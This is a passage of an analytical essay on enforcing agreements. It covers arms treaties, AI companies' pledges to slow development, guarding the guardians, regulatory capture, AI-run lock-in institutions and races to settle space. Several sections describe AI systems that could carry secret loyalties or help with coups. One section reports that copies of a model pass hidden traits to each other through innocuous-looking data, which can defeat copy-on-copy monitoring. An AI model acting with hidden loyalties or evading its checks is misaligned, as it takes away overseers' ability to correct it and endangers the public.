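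Nothing binding has replaced New START. In February, the United States and Russia agreed to resume contacts between their militaries. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

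There are many proposals for a replacement. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), suggests that the five major nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, would have the United States and Russia agree on inspections and exchanges of information instead of limits on the number of weapons. His treaty would let each side see what the other was building, so neither would have to build for the worst case, but it would not stop either from building more.

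### Leaving the landmine ban

Members of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Most countries that joined were unlikely to be invaded, and Russia, China and the United States never joined.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the ban much riskier for Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five followed the treaty's rules by giving six months' notice. Ukraine has tried to suspend its membership, although the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, has remained a member.

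The governments that left the mine ban treaty argue that mines would slow an invading army and that Russia uses them anyway. Supporters of the ban reply that mines mostly kill and injure civilians, often years after a war. Both claims can be true. About 160 countries remain in the treaty, but the withdrawals suggest that some members kept the limit only while it required little sacrifice.

### Restraint is hard to count

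In 1963, President Kennedy warned that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections of civilian reactors probably helped limit the spread. But American promises to defend allies also mattered, and many countries would never have built a bomb anyway. Withdrawals from a treaty are publicly reported, so they are easier to identify than decisions against a weapons programme, which may leave no record.

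Secret cheating can make a treaty look more successful than it is. An observer in 1985 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. Compliance records can also mislead because governments prefer to sign limits they expect to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, was easier to sign because the American, British and Japanese navies were planning fleets that their governments did not want to pay for.

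There are also very few cases. The Washington treaty, the 1987 missile treaty, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention have been in force for a combined total of about 111 years, and three of the four have ended. That is about one ending every 37 years. If each treaty had the same constant risk of ending, three endings would be statistically compatible with a risk of 0.6% to 8% a year. Half of such treaties would end within nine years at the highest rate, but this would take more than a century at the lowest. Even this range is too narrow, because these treaties are famous, New START had a fixed term, and the convention counts as a survivor despite 17 years of Soviet cheating.

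These cases are better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they fail. They show that rivals can keep a limit for more than a decade without trusting each other if each can see what the other is building, but not that a new limit on a different technology would last as long.

### AI companies that say they would slow down together

It is hard for one AI company to hold back alone, as the earlier models suggest. Several companies that build advanced AI say they are moving faster than they would like because their rivals are moving fast. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and it now commits to pausing only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

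Much of what has followed is support for slowing down without a commitment to do so. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which did not bind their employers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies coordinate how fast they develop AI and that governments cooperate too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, but neither promised to slow down by any particular amount. UA.News reports that Jensen Huang disagreed. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models need.

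In September, Anthropic firmly committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safety. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days at first.

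OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay. The delay is probably real, because those documents include a share prospectus from October, in which a false statement would carry legal risk. But AI training is harder to monitor than battleship construction, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or running an old one. The evaluators might solve this, but with an employee's access they could also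 learn things that a competitor would pay for, so their work involves the same conflict between openness and security as an arms inspection.

The companies may also need the government's permission. A private agreement to slow down could count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. President Trump has been sceptical of slowing down. In September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. After the Shenzhen summit, he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but this committed neither to a limit.

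Even an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants companies to pause while governments negotiate an international deal. Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A year's delay under American law would probably use up that whole lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too.

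## What enforcement costs, and who constrains the enforcers

A law that made AI companies wait between models would need inspectors, and the inspectors would need a reason not to ignore violations. Supervisors could monitor the inspectors, but someone would then have to monitor the supervisors. The enforcement costs described so far, such as the tokens students spent on punishment and the patrols that guard fisheries, mostly leave out the cost of keeping enforcers honest.

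The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, points out that this problem seems to call for an infinite number of guards.

### Three guards and a treasure

Hurwicz suggests turning the chain of guards into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Every guard has a watcher, so a fourth guard is unnecessary.

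The circle works only if each guard can see a theft and do something about it, and gains more by reporting it than by joining in. Suppose three guards protect a treasure worth 90, and a guard who reports the others gets a reward of 40. Keeping all three silent would take at least 120, which is more than the treasure is worth. With a reward of 20, the guards could take 30 each, and none would gain by reporting the others. Somebody outside the circle also has to pay the reward, and if the treasure is control of the government, there may be nobody left to pay it.

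Voters can sometimes constrain enforcers by voting out elected officials who do nothing about corrupt police. Ambition can help too. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that advanced their own careers. He also thinks that some people enforce rules because they believe in them, and that well-run societies try to make such people judges.

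These examples show that a finite chain of guards can work, but not how often it does. Hurwicz calls his evidence "casual empiricism" and gives Prohibition as a case where enforcement never worked.

He also rejects the claim that, because no player gains by changing strategy alone, an equilibrium needs no enforcement. That calculation usually includes only moves the rules allow. The junior lawyers in the earlier example could choose only between working 40 hours and working 50, but a real associate under a 40-hour cap could also work 50 and record 40.

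### What rivals do to a state that spends on something else

Even honest enforcers depend on the survival of their state. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers who wanted armies needed taxes, and collecting taxes required officials, records and courts. Rulers who did not build these tended to lose their territory to rulers who did. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

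Even the states that survived had little money left for anything but war. The historian John Brewer estimated that 75% to 85% of British government spending in the 18th century went on war or on debts from earlier wars.

Poland-Lithuania kept a costly value, its nobles' freedom from royal power, but did not survive as a state. The serfs, who made up most of the population, had no share in this freedom. Any member of parliament could veto a whole session's laws, including new taxes. In 1717 parliament limited the army to 24,000 men. Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves.

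The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth tested part of Tilly's argument in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), using data on 374 battles. They found that money mattered more for victory as new weapons and fortifications made war more expensive. United countries responded by building stronger tax systems, while divided ones like Poland stopped competing.

Other researchers doubt that war explains so much. The political scientist Scott Abramson mapped European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that many small ones survived long after they should have vanished if Tilly were right, often because trade had made them rich. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that Latin American governments fought limited wars with borrowed money, and their states did not grow stronger as a result.

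Selection among European states was also fairly slow. Their number fell from 500 to 25 over four centuries, which implies that each state had about a 0.7% chance of disappearing in a given year if no new states formed. Many of those that disappeared merged through marriage, inheritance or national unification. Since 1945, conquest has rarely eliminated a country, and rich countries spend far more on pensions and health care than on their armies. A state with rivals can therefore have plenty of room for costly values while conquest is rare, but that room could shrink quickly if conquest became common again.

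### Officials who advance by serving industry

Selection can also act on enforcers from inside the state. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule gives five companies $2 million each and costs a million customers $10 each. The companies can afford to hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but no customer will spend a week fighting it to save $10.

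Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and limits tended to be stricter in states where the railways' average journey was short. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks.

*Regulatory capture* of this kind can happen without bribes. Suppose one junior official in ten sympathises with the industry, and these officials are one and a half times as likely as the others to win each promotion. After five promotions, they make up 46% of the officials who reach that level, even if nobody changes their mind.

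The prospect of an outside job can have a similar effect. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents were of lower quality. But the prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial regulator who left for private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively than those who stayed, perhaps to show their skill.

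Because both patterns exist, a regulator's friendliness with an industry is weak evidence of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the change. For example, the US drug regulator has tended to approve established companies' drugs faster. Carpenter had shown earlier that an honest regulator might do this without being captured, because it knows more about companies it has dealt with before.

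Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that weakens a rule from capture so bad that the public would be better off without the rule. A slightly captured inspector may still protect most of a fishery. But if Ogilvie is right, the medieval guilds were closer to the second kind.

### Policing in beehives and bodies

Honeybees come remarkably close to Hurwicz's circle. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that grow into males. Biologists measure the resulting conflict by relatedness, roughly the chance that two animals share a gene through recent common descent. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son and 1/4 to a son of the queen. If the queen has mated with *n* males who father equal numbers of workers, her average relatedness to another worker's son is

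1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8, so her genes do better if she leaves their eggs alone. With more than two mates, it falls below 1/4, her relatedness to the queen's sons. Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, which lowers it to about 0.15. Each worker would still pass on more of her genes by laying her own eggs, but she also gains by eating other workers' eggs. The hive's tens of thousands of workers therefore police each other without needing a separate reward, and only about one in a thousand has active ovaries.

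Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks tested this explanation in 2006 with data on 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers policed each other more often in species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. In a second paper that year, they compared honeybees with nine species of wasps and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where nestmates destroyed a larger share of workers' eggs.

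The policing can fail when a new kind of cheat arrives. In 1990, South African beekeepers moved Cape honeybees into the range of another subspecies. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating, and the local workers mostly fail to remove the Cape workers' eggs. The descendants of a single Cape worker have since spread from hive to hive and destroyed tens of thousands of colonies.

Animals' bodies also police their cells. An elephant has roughly a hundred times as many cells as a person, so if each cell were as likely to turn cancerous as a human cell, almost every elephant would get cancer. But Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that cancer kills about 5% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one.

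In 2022, Orsolya Vincze and colleagues studied more than 110,000 zoo mammals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer hardly depended on a species' size. Two larger comparisons in 2025, which included birds and reptiles, found somewhat more cancer in bigger species, though far less than you would expect from their number of cells.

The likely reason is that selection strengthened the defences as species evolved to be larger, because animals with weak defences died before they could breed. Members of a single species have much the same defences, so larger individuals do face a higher risk. In humans, the risk of cancer rises by about 10% for every 10 centimetres of height. Human cancer also becomes common mainly after the ages at which our ancestors had their children, when selection does little to strengthen the defences.

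A world power would never have this reward, because no better-policed rival could replace it if its police became corrupt. Assadi notes Hanson's related worry that a world government without competitors might rot, as firms, legal systems and old software seem to do.

### Enforcers that do not change

AI systems might make up for the lack of competition. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An institution run by such systems could store its goals without error, give every important job to a system that shares those goals, and keep backups around the world. Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Assadi adds that such systems need not age or die, so they would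 not hand power to successors who disagree with them.

An institution needs a yearly risk of failure below about 0.00007% to have an even chance of lasting a million years. The lowest yearly risk compatible with the record of the four arms treaties discussed earlier was 0.6%, more than 8,000 times higher. The claim therefore has to rest on how AI would work rather than on the record of human institutions.

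Finnveden and colleagues suggest that many AI systems judge each case independently and that the majority decide. If each has a 1% chance of getting a case wrong, a majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. The institution could also return systems to an earlier, trusted state and test copies of them in simulated crises. It could use slow and wasteful methods, because it could forbid anyone from building more efficient AI that might threaten it.

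Enforcement might also become very cheap. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips whose combined computing power may match or exceed a human brain's. At that price, having an AI watch each of the world's 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's output. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. The table applies both rates.

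| | Price falls sixfold per decade | Price falls 300-fold per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $700 trillion | $700 trillion |
| 2032 | $117 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 2042 | $19 trillion | $8 billion |

Prices could stop falling, since current hardware is approaching physical limits. But Finnveden and colleagues also think a dominant institution would need far less than a watcher for every person. It might only have to prevent extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised departures into space.

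They argue that such an institution is possible, not that anyone will or should build one. They consider their claims about storing information and defending against rivals solid, but are less sure that anyone can give AI the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they still think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years.

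Majority voting works this well only if the voters make different mistakes. Copies of one system may all make the same mistake, and they may influence each other in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference rarely spread between models with different origins. An institution that used copies to check each other could therefore spread the drift it was trying to catch, and would probably do better with guards of several kinds.

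Others expect AI systems to keep promises by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because systems that resemble today's might understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. He thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

AI enforcement could also start much smaller. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers agreements about future wealth that courts would probably not enforce, and suggests AI-enabled arbitration and enforcement instead. A faulty arbitrator in one such deal would do limited damage, and the parties would learn something about whether to trust AI enforcement on a larger scale.

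### When the protector becomes the threat

An institution strong enough to stop anyone from outcompeting Bostrom's hobbyists could also ban their hobbies. Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now, partly because of the risk of permanent tyranny.

The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thinks succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, because new leaders disagreed with the old ones. Soviet party members also lost faith when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world state, people would have no freer countries to look to, and Caplan points out that the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It would also have no succession if AI systems or people who never aged ran it.

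Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how important he thinks rival countries are in keeping tyranny temporary.

Whether tyranny is permanent matters more than how often it begins. Suppose a free society has a 0.1% chance of becoming a tyranny each year. If tyrannies last 50 years on average, the society will be a tyranny about 5% of the time. If tyrannies never end, the chance that it is a tyranny is 63% after a thousand years and 99% after five thousand.

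Some tyrannies end, or never start, because the people who are supposed to enforce them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that faithfully did those soldiers' jobs would have obeyed. So the reliability that would make AI good at guarding the hobbyists would also remove one of the oldest protections against a bad ruler.

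To address this problem, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) recommends that developers build AI that refuses to help with a coup, check their systems for secret loyalties, and avoid giving a few people sole access to the most powerful systems. These precautions would bring back something like the soldiers' refusal, provided that whoever controls the training cannot quietly train it out of the AI.

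Other safeguards would limit what the enforcer can make permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except the kinds its founders approved in advance, such as changes made by democratic vote. Bostrom describes a safety pact in which a digital mind gives a trusted copy of itself the power to undo changes to its character. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote coordination among several powers than a world government. Such coordination would leave some outside checks on the enforcer in place.

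Requiring several bodies to agree before an enforcer can extend its powers would help too, but vetoes block good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose three independent bodies each have a 10% chance of approving an abuse and a 90% chance of approving a needed measure. Only one abuse in a thousand gets through, but 27% of the needed measures fail. With ten bodies, 65% of them fail. In Poland, where members of parliament each had a veto, only one parliament passed any laws during the 30-year reign of Augustus III. Foreign governments, including some that later divided up the country, bribed members to use their veto.

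## Agreements on how fast to settle space

An enforcer can only punish people it can reach, and settlers who left for other stars at close to the speed of light might stay ahead of any force sent after them. A limit on what they do would therefore have to be in place before they left. The cosmic commons are at stake, and Bostrom expects his hobbyists to lose most of them to faster competitors.

Nobody has observed a race to settle other stars, so arguments about settling them are untested extrapolations from physics and the theory of selection. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is now about one light-day from Earth, while the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than 1,500 light-days away.

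### Why the frontier selects for speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models space settlement as a chain of "seeds", craft that carry what is needed to start a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds up industry there and launches more seeds. The model assumes that nothing travels faster than light, technology has stopped improving, and colonists vary in what they want and are free to act on it. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first at one keeps it.

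Suppose a colony takes a century to build 1,024 seeds, which fly at half the speed of light, and accidents destroy half of them every ten light-years.

| Length of each trip | Seeds that survive | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 light-years | 2 | 280 | 32.1% |
| 100 light-years | 1 | 300 | 33.3% |
| 110 light-years | 0.5 | 320 | 34.4% |

In Hanson's model, selection leaves the frontier to colonists who move as fast as they can without dying out, so on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. For example, colonists who travel 90 light-years at a time double their number of colonies every generation. Those who travel 100 only replace themselves, but they stop less often and are about 1,200 light-years ahead after 100,000 years, while those who travel 110 die out.

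These colonists would devote a great deal of their resources to making seeds tougher. In the example, a shield that halved the losses per light-year would reduce the number of seeds needed from 1,024 to 32, so it would be worth using up to 32 times the resources on each seed. They would have little left for anything else. A line of colonies that used a tenth of its resources for music could survive only by shortening its trips to about 98.5 light-years, and after 100,000 years it would be 170 light-years behind.

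Hanson compares rapid colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. The colonists take whatever supports rapid growth and move on, leaving behind large amounts of resources that take longer to use. He suggests that a wave of such colonists might already have passed through our part of the universe without our noticing. If so, its frontier should be visible somewhere as a wall of new settlement. Astronomers have not found one, but it could be very far away.

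In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He also described how costly values could survive. The race to colonize space selects only weakly against colonies that leave a few people behind when they send out seeds to settle new oases. Those people could fill the whole region and keep it, because he expects conquering a settled oasis not to be worth the effort. Their way of life would depend on habits the race had never tested, so costly values such as music might flourish far behind the frontier even if they are absent at the frontier itself.

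### Catching people who leave early

Anyone who wants to coordinate settlement must do so during what Hanson calls a crucial era, which begins when interstellar travel first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, people there can send richer and more advanced forces after rule-breakers. This gets harder as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home no longer affect the frontier.

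In a 1998 email to the computer engineer Wei Dai, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson wrote that enforced property rights would slow settlement, so "sooners" could slip ahead of everyone else, as some settlers did in Oklahoma before the land officially opened. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.

In the example above, suppose the sooners make trips of 100 light-years, the longest that colonists can sustain indefinitely. Enforcers can gain on them by making 110-light-year trips. Each of these trips gains 3.3 light-years but halves the number of enforcers' colonies.

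| Sooners' lead | Trips needed to catch up | Colonies that must start for one to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 light-years | 1 | 2 |
| 33 light-years | 10 | 1,024 |
| 67 light-years | 20 | about 1 million |
| 100 light-years | 30 | about 1 billion |

Dai suggested that other nearby colonists could do the enforcing by attacking violators' descendants wherever they met them. Hanson answered that violators who stayed ahead of the wave of colonization might not care. He added that people in a region where everyone respected property would still fear falling behind a neighbouring region. This is Bostrom's argument about selection between countries, applied on a larger scale.

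Distance would also weaken agreements between colonies that had settled down. If two colonies are 50,000 light-years apart, neither can learn that the other has cheated until 50,000 years later, and its response takes at least as long to arrive. With the payoffs from the earlier repeated game, they would cooperate only if impatience and the risk of a breakdown together came to less than 0.0007% a year, far below what the record of arms treaties supports. Colonies a few light-years apart could respond to each other within a decade or so, so a chain of local agreements is more likely to hold than a single agreement spanning the galaxy, although it would not restrain the colonists at its outer end, who have empty space in front of them.

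### Building the law into every probe

Bostrom considers enforcement over cosmic distances a technical problem at root. A singleton could give every colonising probe a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, one of which would require each probe to ensure that its offspring had the same desire. As technology improved, the required checks would become stricter, so that the probability of defection approached zero. A singleton could also postpone widespread settlement until it had the necessary technology.

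The checks would have to be extremely strict. Suppose each probe has a one-in-a-million chance of lacking the desire to obey. If a singleton sends one probe to each of 10 billion stars, about 10,000 of them could defect. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, the failure rate would have to be under one in a trillion. Loyal neighbours might stop a defector in the middle of settled space, so the probes at the frontier matter most. Error correction of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe could keep a goal intact from copy to copy, but it would also preserve a badly chosen goal.

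Waiting until the checks were good enough would sacrifice little. The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the furthest reachable point at about 15 billion light-years for a traveller moving at the speed of light. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer, which removes roughly one five-billionth of the reachable volume. A delay of 10,000 years would remove about two millionths of it.

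Waiting 10,000 years to settle space is a small sacrifice for a singleton, or for rivals who all wait. But if one rival secretly leaves at the start, the others may never catch it.

### Racing first and spending later

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that colonists with costly values might be able to compete without any agreement. He imagined a race between "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and "Locusts", who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as the Locusts do, and start spending on what they value only after reaching the most distant galaxies.

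Until then, the Eudaimonians' probes would only have to carry some extra instructions. These might add one part in a billion to the enormous store of astronomical and technical data that any probe needs. Data would be only a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow it down by as little as a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. Random differences, such as collisions with dust or the spacing of stars, would matter far more.

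Cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can go, so the race to settle space ends long before this disadvantage of a trillionth makes any difference. In an endless universe it would eventually be decisive, as a 1% disadvantage was over a thousand generations in the earlier calculation. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to preserve a probe's instructions far better than reproduction preserves an animal's genes.

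Hanson commented that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Other readers raised objections that are harder to answer:

- A mutant that never stopped expanding might outcompete the rest.
- Colonies might have to spend everything they had on defence.
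- The people who paid for the probes would get nothing back.
- The probes themselves might suffer.
- Nobody knows how to write an instruction to produce welfare.

Shulman thought that probes would have too little computing capacity to suffer on a scale that mattered. He also pointed out that a project promising something worthwhile would attract more support than one that only promised expansion. He treated the choice of instructions as a separate problem, which is reasonable in an argument about speed, but the plan is worth nothing unless someone solves that problem.

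Shulman's argument seems strong for values that can be satisfied after the race. It seems much weaker for people who want leisure during the race or refuse to create miserable workers along the way, because they fall a little further behind at every stop. Even if the Eudaimonians kept up with the Locusts, they would get only their share of whatever resources were left. If both sides used up most of the universe's resources while expanding, the Eudaimonians would still lose most of what they wanted.

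### What a faster probe costs

A probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This energy rises without limit as *v* approaches *c*.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy, in multiples of *mc*² | Years to travel a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111,000 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010,000 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001,000 |
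| 99.99% | 69.7 | 1,000,100 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed makes a probe 0.9% faster and takes 3.5 times as much kinetic energy. If the probe has to brake with its own rocket, it must also be about 3.2 times heavier at launch, even with a perfect rocket, so the total energy rises to about 11 times as much. Over a million light years, the faster probe arrives about 9,000 years earlier. If the first to arrive takes everything, that lead might be worth almost any amount of energy, so a race could become very wasteful.

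Sandberg thinks dust and gas would be the first limit on a race to send faster probes. To a very fast probe, the thin hydrogen between the stars is like a particle beam. He calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could travel at about 99.995% before getting that hot. Once all the rivals have reached the limit for the best design, extra energy no longer makes anyone faster.

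Sandberg concludes that the pursuit of speed would not waste a significant share of the universe's resources. If engineers could turn matter entirely into energy, as he assumes, the matter in one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed.

Sandberg makes an exception for rivals who have reached the speed limit and keep sending more probes, like buying lottery tickets, which could use up any amount of resources. He also warns that nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances, so bad rules at the start could lead to great waste later. Computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, and he cites an estimate that using resources now instead of in the far, colder future could reduce the computation they support by a factor of 10³⁰. If that is right, a limit on early consumption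 would protect far more than a speed limit.

A race might also start later than people fear. Over a billion light-years, travelling faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for leaving a year later. Rivals whose technology is still improving are therefore better off waiting, which leaves time to negotiate. But the side with fewer resources would expect to lose an open race once both sides' technology had matured, so it has a reason to leave early and in secret.

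An agreement would have to cover nearby stars as well as distant ones. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years to get there directly, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from closer stars.

### How much would rivals burn?

Neither of Hanson's papers estimates what share of the universe's resources a race would destroy. One participant in an online discussion in 2026 pointed out that both are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. Using all the light a star like the Sun gives off while a signal crosses the galaxy would consume only about a hundred-thousandth of the star's lifetime output. The participant had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy, but now put the chance at about 30%. One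 reason was that probes might reach every star in the galaxy in one or two trips, which would leave very few generations for selection to act on.

Dai, who had discussed property rights with Hanson in 1998, started the 2026 discussion. He argued that rivals in space can each burn some of the total resources to get a larger share, so the total is not fixed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this. He guessed that a very small fraction of resources would be enough to send a vast number of probes at nearly top speed, so burning more would not help. Dai replied that rivals could still compete by sending more ships, including warships, and offered a simple model.

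Two rivals, A and B, each own half of a home galaxy. They compete for a second galaxy of the same size, which they divide in proportion to how much of the first each has burned. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A keeps burning until one more unit burned gains it only one unit of the second galaxy, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The rivals are identical, so they burn the same amount and the condition becomes 1/(4*a*) = 1. Each burns 0.25, half of what it owns, and ends up with 0.75. If they had burned nothing and shared the second galaxy equally, each would have had 1.

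If *n* equal rivals each start with 1/*n* of the home galaxy, each burns (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the galaxy. Together they burn (*n* − 1)/*n* of it, which is 90% for ten rivals and 99% for a hundred.

These results depend heavily on the rule for dividing the second galaxy. Under that rule, if both rivals have burned a billionth of a galaxy, one of them can raise its share from a half to two-thirds by burning another billionth. There is no physical reason to expect such a large reward for burning so little. If burning ten times as much only improved a rival's odds from even to about 1.26 to 1, two rivals would burn 5% of the home galaxy instead of half. If burning more than a millionth of a galaxy made no further difference, neither would burn more than that.

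The share of resources lost also depends on the size of the prize. If the two rivals were competing for ten galaxies under Dai's rule, they would burn their entire home galaxy, which is only one galaxy in eleven. The new colonies might then burn those ten in a race for the next hundred. Shulman would answer that the last colonies have nothing left to race for. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost fifth of its radius. If colonists crossed that last fifth in a single trip, at least half of the resources would survive, even if they had burned everything closer.

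An agreement on how fast to settle space might save most of the reachable universe or almost none of it, depending on what extra effort achieves near the speed limit, which nobody has measured.

### Who may own a distant star

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids "national appropriation" of space by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. It also makes governments responsible for supervising their companies in space. It sets no limit on how fast anyone may settle, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Members have kept to the ban so far, but no country has yet been able to take much of value.

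Governments disagree about whether the ban covers materials that a company has dug up. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they mine in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to govern such mining, but no country that launches its own astronauts has ratified it. Without a system for sharing out resources, a ban on claims leaves them to whoever gets to them first, which is the condition that starts the race in Hanson's model.

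Dai suggested in 1998 that the parties could instead divide up the rights to the stars before anyone left home, and that each could then settle its own part at whatever pace it liked. Like halibut crews with catch shares, colonists with secure rights to their own part of space would have no reason to burn resources for speed.

Interest in such agreements has grown because advanced AI might make distant settlement possible much sooner. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought listed rules for space resources among the things governments should prepare before AI greatly speeds up growth. Forethought also considers deals about future wealth, which could include dividing galaxies that nobody can reach yet.

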